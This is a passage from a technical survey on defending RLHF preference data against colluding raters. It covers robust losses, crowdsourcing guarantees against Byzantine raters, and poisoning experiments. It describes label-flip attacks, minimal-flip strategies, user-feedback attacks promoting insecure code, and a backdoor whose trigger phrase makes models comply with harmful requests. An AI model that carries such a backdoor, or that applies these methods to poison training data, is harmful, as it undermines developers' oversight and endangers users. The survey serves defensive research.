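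R3M also helped on human preference data without added errors. Llama-2 7B's win rate against its starting version was 64% with R3M and 60% with DPO on dialogue, and 62% with R3M and 58% with DPO on summaries. R3M treated 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as suspect, and the AI model Claude 3 disagreed with the suspect labels more often than with the rest. This is some evidence that R3M finds real mistakes, but it doesn't show whether R3M would find coordinated ones.

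Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) consider a stronger attacker in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, one who inspects the finished dataset and then changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including both the labels and the recorded behavior. Mandal and colleagues fit the scores with a trimmed likelihood. They keep the share $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs that the current scores explain best, refit the scores to those pairs, and repeat until the fit stops improving. They then look for a policy that does well even if the fitted scores are somewhat wrong.

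The damage an attacker can still do depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviors. If the comparisons vary enough in every direction, the drop in performance is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these two terms are 0.1 and about 0.32, before multiplying by constants that can be large.

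A ring's choice of topic matters because of the coverage condition. In the best case, the bound is divided by a number that measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. A specialist topic with few pairs is likely to be such a direction, so the guarantee is weakest where a ring needs the fewest labels. The proofs also apply only to a simplified setting in which rewards and outcomes are linear in known features, and Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

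The newest of these defenses removes the pairs that could do the most damage if their labels were flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO for a simple class of models in which flipping a label shifts the pair's gradient, its push on the model, by a fixed amount. This amount depends on how much the two answers' features differ, so a developer can compute it before training. If at most $K$ labels are wrong, the developer removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts. A milder version gives those pairs less weight instead.

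Yang, Xu and Lai prove a bound on how far any $K$ flips can move the training gradient from its value on the full, clean data. The bound includes the error from discarding good pairs. The version that a developer can compute from the shifts alone is never smaller than the largest change that $K$ flips could make to the gradient in ordinary DPO, so the theorem doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. They also say that the theorem does not rank methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the flips fell on high-impact pairs. A ring promoting insecure code might avoid those pairs unintentionally, because two programs that differ in one unsafe line would probably have similar features.

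### Feedback that arrives during training

Some developers collect comparisons while the model trains, which lets the training method choose what to ask about next. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study this setting with one comparison per round and at most $C$ flipped labels in total. Their method gives less weight to comparisons about which the current estimates are uncertain. The flips then add a total performance loss at most proportional to $C$, however the attacker chooses them, and over a long run this can be small per round. But this is again a limit on the total, and the attacker can still use all $C$ flips on one kind of comparison.

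Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, limit the attacker more tightly. Their method compares each new behavior with a fixed reference $m$ times, and the attacker can change at most $C$ of those $m$ results. This rules out the concentration that defeats the other methods. If $\bar{o}$ is the share of comparisons that the new behavior wins, the method raises it to

$$\bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar{o})$$

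The increase is largest for behaviors that did badly, so that training keeps trying options the attacker may have marked down. The adjustment never changes the order of two behaviors, so if the attacker has changed enough results to put a worse behavior ahead, that behavior stays ahead.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that training still finds a nearly optimal policy if $m$, the number of comparisons per behavior, is large enough compared with $C$, the number of results the attacker can change. In their simulation, an agent moving around a grid chose the best action 97.72% of the time, with or without the attack. But the simulated attack was extremely weak. With the values they give for the grid, their formulas set $m$ at about 8 trillion and $C$ at about 5 million. The attacker could therefore change only about one result in 1.6 million, whereas a single colluding rater on a panel of five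 controls one result in five.

No algorithm can defend against an attacker who can change any number of results for the same behavior. When only one rater judges each pair, a bad rater casts the only vote on that pair. A loss function cannot limit how many votes an attacker changes per comparison, so the platform has to do so through how it assigns work to raters.

### Tests against a bias that runs through the data

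The defenses so far look for wrong labels, but a bias can enter a model even when every label is right. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied this problem in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness and preferred the good ones. Only the winning answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.1%. People who labeled such pairs in a follow-up survey showed the same pattern.

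A preference label records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so training rewarded the keyword as well as the quality. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100% with both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model. When Hahm and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, similar training data also strengthened other biases, including sexist claims and promotion of particular brands.

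They then tried three kinds of reward model meant to resist misleading patterns:

- WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, let the keyword reach 100% of answers. The trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 90% of the time.
- InfoRM, which tries to filter out irrelevant information, held the keyword to 59%, but the win rate reached only 64%.
- RRM, which adds altered training pairs to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, held it to 67%, with a win rate of 70%.

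Another method tested was to repeatedly collect new preferences on the trained model's answers and retrain the reward model. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly. None of the methods removed the bias without losing some of the gain in quality.

These results are only indirect evidence about rings. Hahm and colleagues did not test rDPO, R3M or trimming, and nobody in their experiments voted dishonestly. The bias came from the answers. Most raters don't write the answers, so a ring that wants to promote a brand has to work with the pairs it receives. A robust loss may detect the ring's vote when the answer that mentions the brand is clearly worse, because the vote contradicts what the model learns from other pairs. If that answer is better or about as good, the vote looks like an honest one.

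In an experiment closer to a ring's situation, Hahm and colleagues mixed some of the biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset and trained new reward models on the result. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the bias grew about as much as with the original biased dataset. In a separate test, a reward model trained on the original biased dataset raised the keyword's frequency from 10% to 21% of answers in a language model that had never linked the keyword to quality. A reward model is trained only on answers and labels, so the same pairs would have the same effect if a ring had produced them. But 5% of a dataset of 100,000 is 5,000 pairs, five times as many as the ring needed to reverse the single topic. A bias confined to one topic might take fewer pairs, but Hahm and colleagues did not test this.

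## Guarantees that hold when bad raters collude

Researchers have proved that some methods work against any group of colluding raters, however they coordinate. The proofs require something beyond the votes themselves, usually a majority of honest raters or a few ratings that the operator trusts. Most also require far more votes than RLHF datasets contain.

### Why half the raters is the limit

Suppose ten raters compare secure programs with insecure ones. Five are honest and prefer the secure programs. The other five collude and vote exactly as honest raters would if the insecure programs were better. Now suppose instead that the insecure programs are better, the second five raters are honest, and the first five collude. The votes could be the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the votes must then give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them, and collecting more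 votes from the same raters would not help.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) prove in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, no algorithm can guarantee a more than 50% chance of getting close to the true scores for every possible set of scores if colluding raters hold at least half of the accounts.

The ring can vote honestly on every topic except security, so an operator who knows that the labels on cooking and history are right still can't tell which five raters to believe about security. The operator needs information about security or about the raters themselves.

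### Proofs that need an honest majority

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, come close to the limit of one half. They assume that at least $n/2+2$ of the $n$ raters are honest, meaning that each makes independent errors at a constant rate below one half. The others may do anything, including copying each other perfectly. The method starts from how often each two raters agree:

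$$P(\text{raters } j \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) = 1 - e_j - e_k + 2e_je_k + 2c_{jk}$$

Here $e_j$ is rater $j$'s average error rate, and $c_{jk}$ is the covariance between the errors of raters $j$ and $k$. An honest rater has zero covariance with everyone, because a constant error rate doesn't rise and fall with anyone else's.

The algorithm looks for error rates and covariances that fit the observed agreement and leave at least $n/2+2$ raters with zero covariance. Only one solution can meet these conditions, because any two groups of that size share at least four raters, and the accuracy of three raters with independent errors can be calculated from their agreement, as Parisi and colleagues do. Everyone else's error rate then follows from how often they agree with those three.

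The Dawid-Skene loop gave a perfect score to the three accounts that all submit the same coin toss. The theorem requires at least seven honest raters alongside them. The three accounts agree with each honest rater half of the time, so the method correctly gives them an error rate of 50%. It attributes their perfect agreement with each other to a covariance of 0.25.

In practice, the operator has only estimates of the agreement rates. If each estimate is within a small distance $\beta$ of the true rate, every calculated error rate is within $C\beta^{1/4}$ of its true value, where $C$ depends on how accurate the honest raters are.

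The method is better at catching a ring that rates badly on many pairs than one that does so on only a few. The accounts that promote insecure code on 1% of pairs and rate well on the rest have a covariance of only 0.009 with each other. Honest raters can easily have a higher covariance, because some pairs are harder than others. The correlations implied by Kohli's estimates for human labels would give raters who are right 80% of the time covariances of 0.013 to 0.026. Honest raters would then violate the assumption of independent errors more than the ring does.

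A ring with few accounts in the pool can also hold most of the seats on a panel. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, address this with reputation scores, which they first proposed in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014). Every item on which raters disagree creates two penalty points, one for each side. A "soft" version divides each point equally among the raters on that side, so a lone dissenter on a panel of five receives a whole point and the other four receive a quarter each. But if a ring fills three of the five seats and both honest raters oppose it, the honest raters receive half a point each and the ring's members only a third.

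The "hard" version gives each penalty point to just one rater on that side, spreading the points as evenly as possible over the whole pool. Suppose 300 honest raters each judge ten of 1,000 items without error, so every item has three honest votes. A ring of four accounts votes wrongly on all 1,000. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that majority voting gets every item wrong in such a case, as does the Dawid-Skene loop when it starts from majority vote. But the ring's four accounts must share 1,000 penalty points, or 250 each, while no honest rater needs more than four. If the operator settles each item in favor of the side whose penalized rater has fewer points, all 1,000 labels are correct.

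A ring that votes more cleverly can corrupt more items, but only up to a limit. Suppose the honest raters alone carry one point for every item, and let $d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots$ be their point totals. If honest raters make no mistakes, a ring of $k$ accounts can corrupt at most $\sum_{i=1}^{2k} d_i$ items. In the example, the ring has four accounts, so the limit is the sum of the eight largest totals, or 32 items, however the accounts vote. Each honest rater who makes mistakes adds another term to the sum, so if a tenth of them do, the limit rises above 150 items. On preference pairs, nearly every honest rater is sometimes wrong, so the limit covers the whole dataset.

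Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that no method can prevent all damage without outside information about accounts or items. If at most $k$ honest raters have judged a set of items, a ring of $k$ accounts can copy their work with the labels reversed. In the worst case, at least half of those items get the wrong label. This is the symmetry argument applied to one topic. If four honest specialists cover a topic of 1,500 pairs, four ring accounts with access to it can cause at least 750 wrong labels, even if the rest of the pool contains thousands of honest raters.

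The scores also helped on five real datasets with no known collusion. Removing up to ten raters with the highest hard penalties improved majority voting's accuracy by 3.7% on average. But Jagabathula and colleagues report the best result over ten choices of how many raters to remove, and an operator without the right answers couldn't tell which choice was best.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses a table of how often each pair of raters agrees (the second moments of the votes). It assumes honest raters follow the Dawid-Skene model, in which a rater's error rate can depend on the true label. With $K$ possible labels, $K^2$ numbers can describe how an honest rater agrees with everyone else. The honest raters' rows in the table are therefore built from at most $K^2$ basic patterns, while colluding raters' rows need not be. The algorithm removes the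 table's diagonal and any isolated outliers, then sorts the raters into two clusters.

The method requires more than $K^2$ honest raters, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. That means at least five for two labels, or ten if raters can also call a tie. The operator has to decide which cluster is honest, either by assuming it is the larger one or by knowing one rater to trust. With a trusted rater, the method could in principle work even if the ring outnumbers everyone else. Once the honest cluster is chosen, the method combines the suspected ring's votes into a single vote, which is about the right weight for accounts that copy each other. However, the evidence for the clustering is experimental, and the method assumes that the ring cannot see the honest raters' votes.

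### A reliable minority and a few trusted ratings

A manager who rates some items personally does not need most raters to be honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers $n$ raters and $m$ items, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. The aim is to find the best share $\beta$ of the items. Each rater rates about $k$ random items. At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning they make independent errors and, on average, rank items in roughly the same order as the manager. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager rates about $k_0$ random items after all the raters have finished, so colluders cannot adapt to the manager's ratings.

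Reliable raters mostly agree, so if they make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ raters, they should form a cluster of at least $\alpha n$. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size can exist, and the manager can use their own ratings to identify the reliable one. If a fifth of raters are reliable, the colluding raters can form at most four false clusters as large as the true one.

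The difficulty is that two raters seldom judge the same items, so the algorithm can't just compare them directly. It works in three steps:

1. It fills in a table of which items each rater would place in the best share $\beta$. The entries should match the ratings that exist, subject to a limit on the table's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which forces raters to share a small number of patterns.
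2. It compares each rater's completed row with the manager's ratings and keeps the $\alpha n$ rows that match best.
3. It averages those rows and rounds the result to a definite set of items.

No row may select more than $\beta m$ items. Without this rule, a spammer who rated half of all items highly would have too much influence when only a tenth of the items were good.

When there are as many items as raters, the chosen items are on average at most $\epsilon$ worse than the truly best ones, with a probability of at least 99%, provided that

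$$k \ge \frac{C_1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C_2\,\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Neither bound contains $n$, so the work required from each rater and from the manager doesn't grow with the number of raters. The table shows how this work increases as the reliable share of raters falls, for an operator who wants the better half of the items ($\beta = 0.5$) with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It uses 1 for both constants, so the growth is more informative than the individual values.

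| Reliable share of raters | Ratings from each rater | Ratings from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39,000 | 640 |
| 40% | 310,000 | 780 |
| 20% | 2,500,000 | 920 |
| 10% | 20,000,000 | 1,060 |

Each time the share of reliable raters halves, every rater has to do eight times as much work, but the manager has to provide only about 140 more ratings. The manager's work grows slowly because the crowd's ratings have already narrowed the possibilities to a few complete answers, and the manager only has to choose between them.

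The figures in the raters' column are clearly impractical, but they may be far higher than necessary. Steinhardt and colleagues hope a better proof could reduce $k$ to around $\log(1/\alpha)/(\min(\alpha,\beta)\,\epsilon^2)$, or about 800 ratings when a fifth of raters are reliable. The manager's share of the work is already close to the minimum.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) separates this idea into two parts. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm uses a small amount of trusted data to choose from that list, so the result can be no more accurate than the best answer on it. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists even for the basic problem of estimating an average, and researchers had still not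 settled the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data.

Reliable raters can be far rarer still if the pool is enormous. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows how to recover nearly all the labels with a fixed number of trusted answers, provided the share of reliable raters is above $1/(2-2p)^r$. Here $r$ is the number of random items each rater judges, and $p$ is the rate at which reliable raters are wrong. With ten items per rater, the threshold is one reliable rater in 1,024 if reliable raters make no errors, and about one in 110 if they are wrong 20% of the time. With one item per rater, it is at least one half. Below the threshold, colluding raters can make the votes look completely random. The proof also needs more than $n^r$ raters for $n$ items, so 1,000 items with only two judgements per rater already require over a million raters.

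These guarantees again limit the average error, so a ring can distort the ratings on one topic without exceeding the limit. Suppose 1,500 of 100,000 answers concern the ring's topic. Those answers can fill at most 3% of the places in the better half, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the topic no protection. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.03 multiplies the raters' work by about 120 and the manager's by about 14.

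If a manager rated 920 randomly chosen answers, only about 14 would concern that topic, and the rest wouldn't separate the ring from honest raters. The manager would probably do better to find topics on which large groups of raters disagree and use the trusted ratings there, though Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this approach.

### When raters compare answers with each other

Colluding raters can corrupt the comparisons in preference data without leaving contradictions. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five items and seven comparisons. An attacker changes only the three comparisons between a favored pair of items and the other three items. This doubles the favored items' weights (the exponentials of their Bradley-Terry scores), and the altered data fit the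 false weights perfectly.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited votes on each comparison, an operator can identify the true scores only if honest comparisons between any two groups outnumber corrupted ones, however the items are divided. When the platform chooses at random which items to compare, the limit on corruption is a quarter of the comparisons involving each item. Their algorithm searches for loops of comparisons that contradict each other, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It tolerates a constant share of corruption when there are many comparisons per item, but only a shrinking share when there are few.

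Agarwal and colleagues assume that some comparisons are entirely uncorrupted, while Datar and colleagues allow colluding raters to vote on every comparison, know the true scores and all the honest votes, and coordinate freely. These raters are much stronger opponents than the adversaries in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016), who only reverse the honest voting probabilities. Datar and colleagues' algorithm asks the same group of raters to compare one item with each of its rivals. It then checks every subset of the rivals for raters whose combined votes are far from the median, removes those raters if there are too many of them, and ranks the items with a standard method, Rank Centrality.

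This works for any ring smaller than half the pool, and the error shrinks to zero as the number of items grows, but extremely slowly. At a million items, the bound on the relative error is still above 200, even though an error of around 1 is already no better than ignoring the votes. With the settings used in the proof, the algorithm wouldn't remove any raters until there were more than $10^{21}$ items.

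Datar and colleagues therefore loosened the settings for their experiments, which used 200 items and 100 votes per comparison. When about 30% of voters reversed every preference, Rank Centrality alone produced a ranking that was close to random. The new algorithm did worst against a ring whose members all voted according to one arbitrary order, but its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality.

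### What carries over to RLHF

The impossibility result carries over to RLHF more easily than the guarantees do. It requires only two equally plausible worlds that produce the same votes, and small panels don't make those worlds easier to tell apart. A language model that has already learned that insecure code is worse can distinguish them, but what it has learned is a form of outside information.

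MultiPref has only four votes per pair, but Datar and colleagues' theorem requires more than 8,000 votes on every comparison when there are 10,000 answers and a ring holds 40% of accounts. Steinhardt and colleagues' theorem also requires many ratings per item. If there are more items than raters, each rater must rate proportionally more items, so every item still needs about as many ratings as the middle column of the table shows.

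Kleindessner and Awasthi's method doesn't require large panels, but every two raters must have judged many of the same pairs. In a pool the size of MultiPref's, they would need about 2,900 pairs in common for the theory to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all the estimated agreement rates are within 5 percentage points of their true values. Two MultiPref raters have only two or three in common. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) shows how to fill in a table of such rates when many entries are missing and some are badly wrong, but it still needs enough accurate entries. The hard-penalty method is the best suited to small panels, since its worked example used only three honest votes per item, but its guarantee fails when most honest raters make mistakes.

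If only one rater judges each pair, there are no agreement rates to measure and no disagreements to penalize. The proofs for pairwise comparisons also fail, because annotators don't compare answers to different prompts. When a prompt has two answers, their ranking depends on a single comparison, so a rater who corrupts it corrupts the whole ranking for that prompt. InstructGPT collected many comparisons per prompt, but each prompt's comparisons all came from one person. *CURATRON* (2024) applies a proof of this type to language-model preferences and can recover a good ranking when an attacker changes a few entries in a table of win rates. But the proof doesn't allow even one corrupted entry unless the table covers more than 1,000 answers.

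**No agreed right answer.** Bradley-Terry proofs allow honest raters to disagree by chance, but assume that everyone shares the same underlying scores. On subjective items, Jagabathula and colleagues treat the population's majority opinion as the truth, and a ring can change that majority by adding accounts. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable raters as those who rank items as the manager does, so an honest minority with different values counts as unreliable. This definition suits a developer who uses raters to extend the designers' judgement, but a developer who wants to learn what the public thinks would need trusted ratings from a representative sample.

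Most of these proofs recover labels for a fixed list of items, while a reward model applies what it learns to new items. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) studies a learner that also generalizes. With one rater per item and no trusted answers, the paper can guarantee only that the learner's error rate is no higher than about the share of bad raters. If 60% of raters are bad, that limit is about 60%, which is worse than guessing at random between two labels.

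With several raters per item and a fixed number of trusted answers, the learner can become as accurate as the operator likes, even if 80% of raters collude. Suppose the other 20% are wrong 1% of the time. A wrong answer can get at most 80.2% of the votes on average, so if more raters than that agree, they must be right. Otherwise, the operator asks the trusted source and removes everyone who was wrong, which is at least 19.8% of the pool, almost all of them colluders.

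This guarantee is the closest match to RLHF, because a few trusted judgements can improve the labels on many other pairs. But the proof requires honest raters' error rate to be below one sixteenth of their share of the pool. If honest raters make up a fifth of the pool, they must be wrong on less than 1.25% of items, whereas MultiPref's raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs.

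## Experiments with coordinated labels and votes

The proofs describe the worst that a ring could do. Other researchers have changed part of a preference dataset, trained a language model on the result and measured the effect. Several attacks worked when the attacker supplied between 1% and 5% of the data. Two accounts can supply 1% of the labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs if one rater judges each pair and each rater judges 500.

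### How many accounts a percentage represents

The conversion depends on the size of the pool. This table assumes that every account in a pool does the same amount of work:

| Pool | Accounts | Accounts supplying 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | less than 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The 100,000-pair example | 200 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 2 | 11 | 23 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 6,400 | 64 | 320 | 640 |

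The percentages in the last two rows are shares of individual votes, and the majority of a panel decides each final label. With five-rater panels, deciding 1% of the final labels for 100,000 pairs takes three votes on each of 1,000 pairs. Six accounts could cast those 3,000 votes at 500 each if they could choose their pairs.

These figures are minimums, because two accounts corrupt 1% of the data only if every label they give is wrong. Such accounts would quickly fail a check against gold questions, whose answers the operator already knows. If each account answered 90% of its pairs honestly, the same attack would need 20 accounts, a tenth of the pool. If each answered 98% honestly, it would need 100, or half the pool.

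The attacker may also need to label particular pairs. In some experiments, the attacker looks through the whole dataset and picks which labels to change. Ten accounts can supply 5,000 labels, but if the platform assigns pairs at random, those accounts will receive only about 250 of the 5,000 pairs the attacker wanted.

In the training experiments below, one party plans each attack and carries it out without mistakes, except where two attackers work separately. The models have between 1.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models. None of the researchers put their labels through a labeling company's quality checks. Of these simplifications, the absence of mistakes may matter least. In the earlier example of a ring with 1,000 labels on a topic of 1,500 pairs, members who failed to give the planned label a fifth of the time would still mislabel more than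 half of the pairs.

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

The first attacks on preference data, from 2023 and 2024, differ in how much the attacker controls. RankPoison only flips labels, to make a model write longer answers. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger. In Best-of-Venom and PoisonBench, the attacker typically controls both the prompts and the answers, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Hypnosis*. Most raters can't write the answers they judge, so RankPoison is the closest of the four to what a ring of colluding raters could do.

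Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels an attacker would have to flip to produce a chosen reward model. They start with a simplified model that describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the two answers' features on pair $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the label favors the first answer. The best-fitting weights depend on the labels only through the sum

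$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i v_i$$

so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model.

Suppose length is the only feature and raters have always preferred the shorter answer. The two necklace answers differ by 303 words. Reversing the label on that pair changes the sum as much as reversing the labels on three pairs that differ by 101 words each, so an attacker could reverse that one label instead of those three. Real reward models have thousands of features, but if there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of labels still give the same sum.

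To state the limit on this saving, let $d$ list the planned change to each pair's label, and let $Pd$ be the part of $d$ that affects the sum (its projection onto the feature differences). Any other plan $\zeta$ with the same effect has the same projection, so multiplying $\zeta$ by $Pd$ entry by entry and adding up always gives $\lVert Pd\rVert_2^2$. This leads to a lower bound:

$$\text{number of flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert Pd\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pd\rVert_\infty}$$

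The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Pd$, and the denominator is the largest absolute entry of $Pd$. In the length example, the bound is exactly one flip. Kusaka and colleagues also prove an upper bound that never exceeds the number of flips in the original plan. In their tests on artificial data, the true minimum lay between the lower bound and the sum of the absolute entries of $Pd$, which was three to four times larger.

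The savings in these tests appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. They grew faster with dataset size when the original plan was to flip labels at random than when it came from RankPoison, probably because random flips largely cancel out in the sum.

Kusaka and colleagues then used RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels in two public datasets, reduced the number of flips with their method, and trained three models on each version with DPO. The table shows how much longer the models' answers became, compared with training on the original labels:

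| Dataset and model | Longer with 5% flipped | Longer with fewer flips | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 30% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20% |

The results in the second column are more worrying. Flipping 5% of labels at random would only reduce a score gap of 2 to about 1.7, but flipping the same number of deliberately chosen labels more than doubled the length of both Llama models' answers on HH-RLHF. Length may be unusually easy to manipulate, though, since Wu's reward models came to favor longer answers even when the errors were random.

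The extra saving is modest. HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, so 5% is about 8,000 labels, or 16 accounts at 500 labels each. A 30% saving would reduce this to 11 accounts, but it also halved the effect on Phi-3.5-mini. There was no saving on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than training pairs.

A ring would also struggle to use the method, because the attacker has to know the reward model's features and everyone else's labels, and raters usually see only their own tasks. The bound is more useful to a developer who wants to know how far a given number of untrusted labels could move the reward model. If training leaves the features unchanged, using more features never lowers the minimum number of flips and may raise it. If training also changes the features, the attacker can need far fewer flips in the worst case, but Kusaka and colleagues consider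 that case too pessimistic to expect in practice.

### What one user's feedback can add

Some companies also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ordinary users. Hillel and colleagues tested whether one user could exploit this without writing the model's answers. Their simulated user got the model to produce a false or harmful statement some of the time, and gave each such statement a thumbs-up. They mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the mixture, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from single answers rated good or bad.

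In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer:

| What the attacker promoted | In multiple-choice questions | In open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No lasting change |
| False financial news | 81%, against 34% without the attack | No lasting change |
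| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would probably have missed the attack.

The difference between the columns matters because people mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions. For the animal and the news, the model reverted to what it had learned before, even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the model gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned before. The accounts promoting insecure code for one software library would therefore have chosen one of the easier targets.

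Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 bad examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. One account giving 500 ratings could supply five times that many bad examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback has little effect because it concerns other subjects, just as correct labels on other topics did little to protect the 1,500-pair topic. Thousands of honest users rating answers to the same financial question might well have outweighed the attacker, but the experiments did not test this.

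The training method also made a large difference. With DPO in place of KTO, the attacker's claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those with KTO, but the multiple-choice effect is much smaller. The experiment shows that DPO doesn't entirely remove the weakness, but not that one user could do much damage to a model trained with it. Commercial developers may also filter user feedback in ways that outsiders can't test.

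### Attacks on more than one training stage

Before developers train a model on preferences, they usually fine-tune it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when attackers corrupt both stages. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 so that a trigger phrase would make the models comply with harmful requests, then measured how often the models complied when the phrase was present.

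Corrupting only the example answers worked at first. Changing 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) made the models comply more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training then brought this rate close to zero. A developer who tested the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, but wrong preference labels could bring it back.

With DPO and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, the results were:

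| Refusal examples changed | Preference pairs flipped | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the stages. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so the totals aren't comparable. Changing 0.5% of the refusals means changing only about 23 examples. In the 100,000-pair example, two accounts could supply 1% of the preference labels, while 1.5% or 2% would take three or four. By changing those 23 refusals, the attacker would therefore need one or two fewer accounts.

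The results were different when the developer trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs or corrupting the example answers had almost no effect on its own. When the attacker did both, the larger models often complied, although the smallest still resisted. If a ring's members both write example answers and compare outputs, separate checks on the two kinds of work could each find little wrong.

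Sanderson and colleagues also tried two attackers who didn't know about each other and used different trigger phrases. With a reward model, one phrase had no measurable effect and the other had almost none. Both attackers changed less data than the single attacker had, so the results aren't directly comparable. They are still consistent with the earlier point about shared targets, since separate attackers don't reinforce each other's triggers.

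These backdoors need the trigger to appear in the prompts of the flipped pairs. Raters who write their own prompts can insert one, but raters who only compare answers would have to use a phrase that is already there, such as the name of a software library.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets anyone rate AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site ranks the models with Bradley-Terry scores. It opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Its rankings are now valuable, and by June 2026 the company had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from its paid evaluation service, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. A person with many accounts could therefore profit from moving a model up. Researchers also use data from such platforms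 to train reward models, so the votes can end up in training data.

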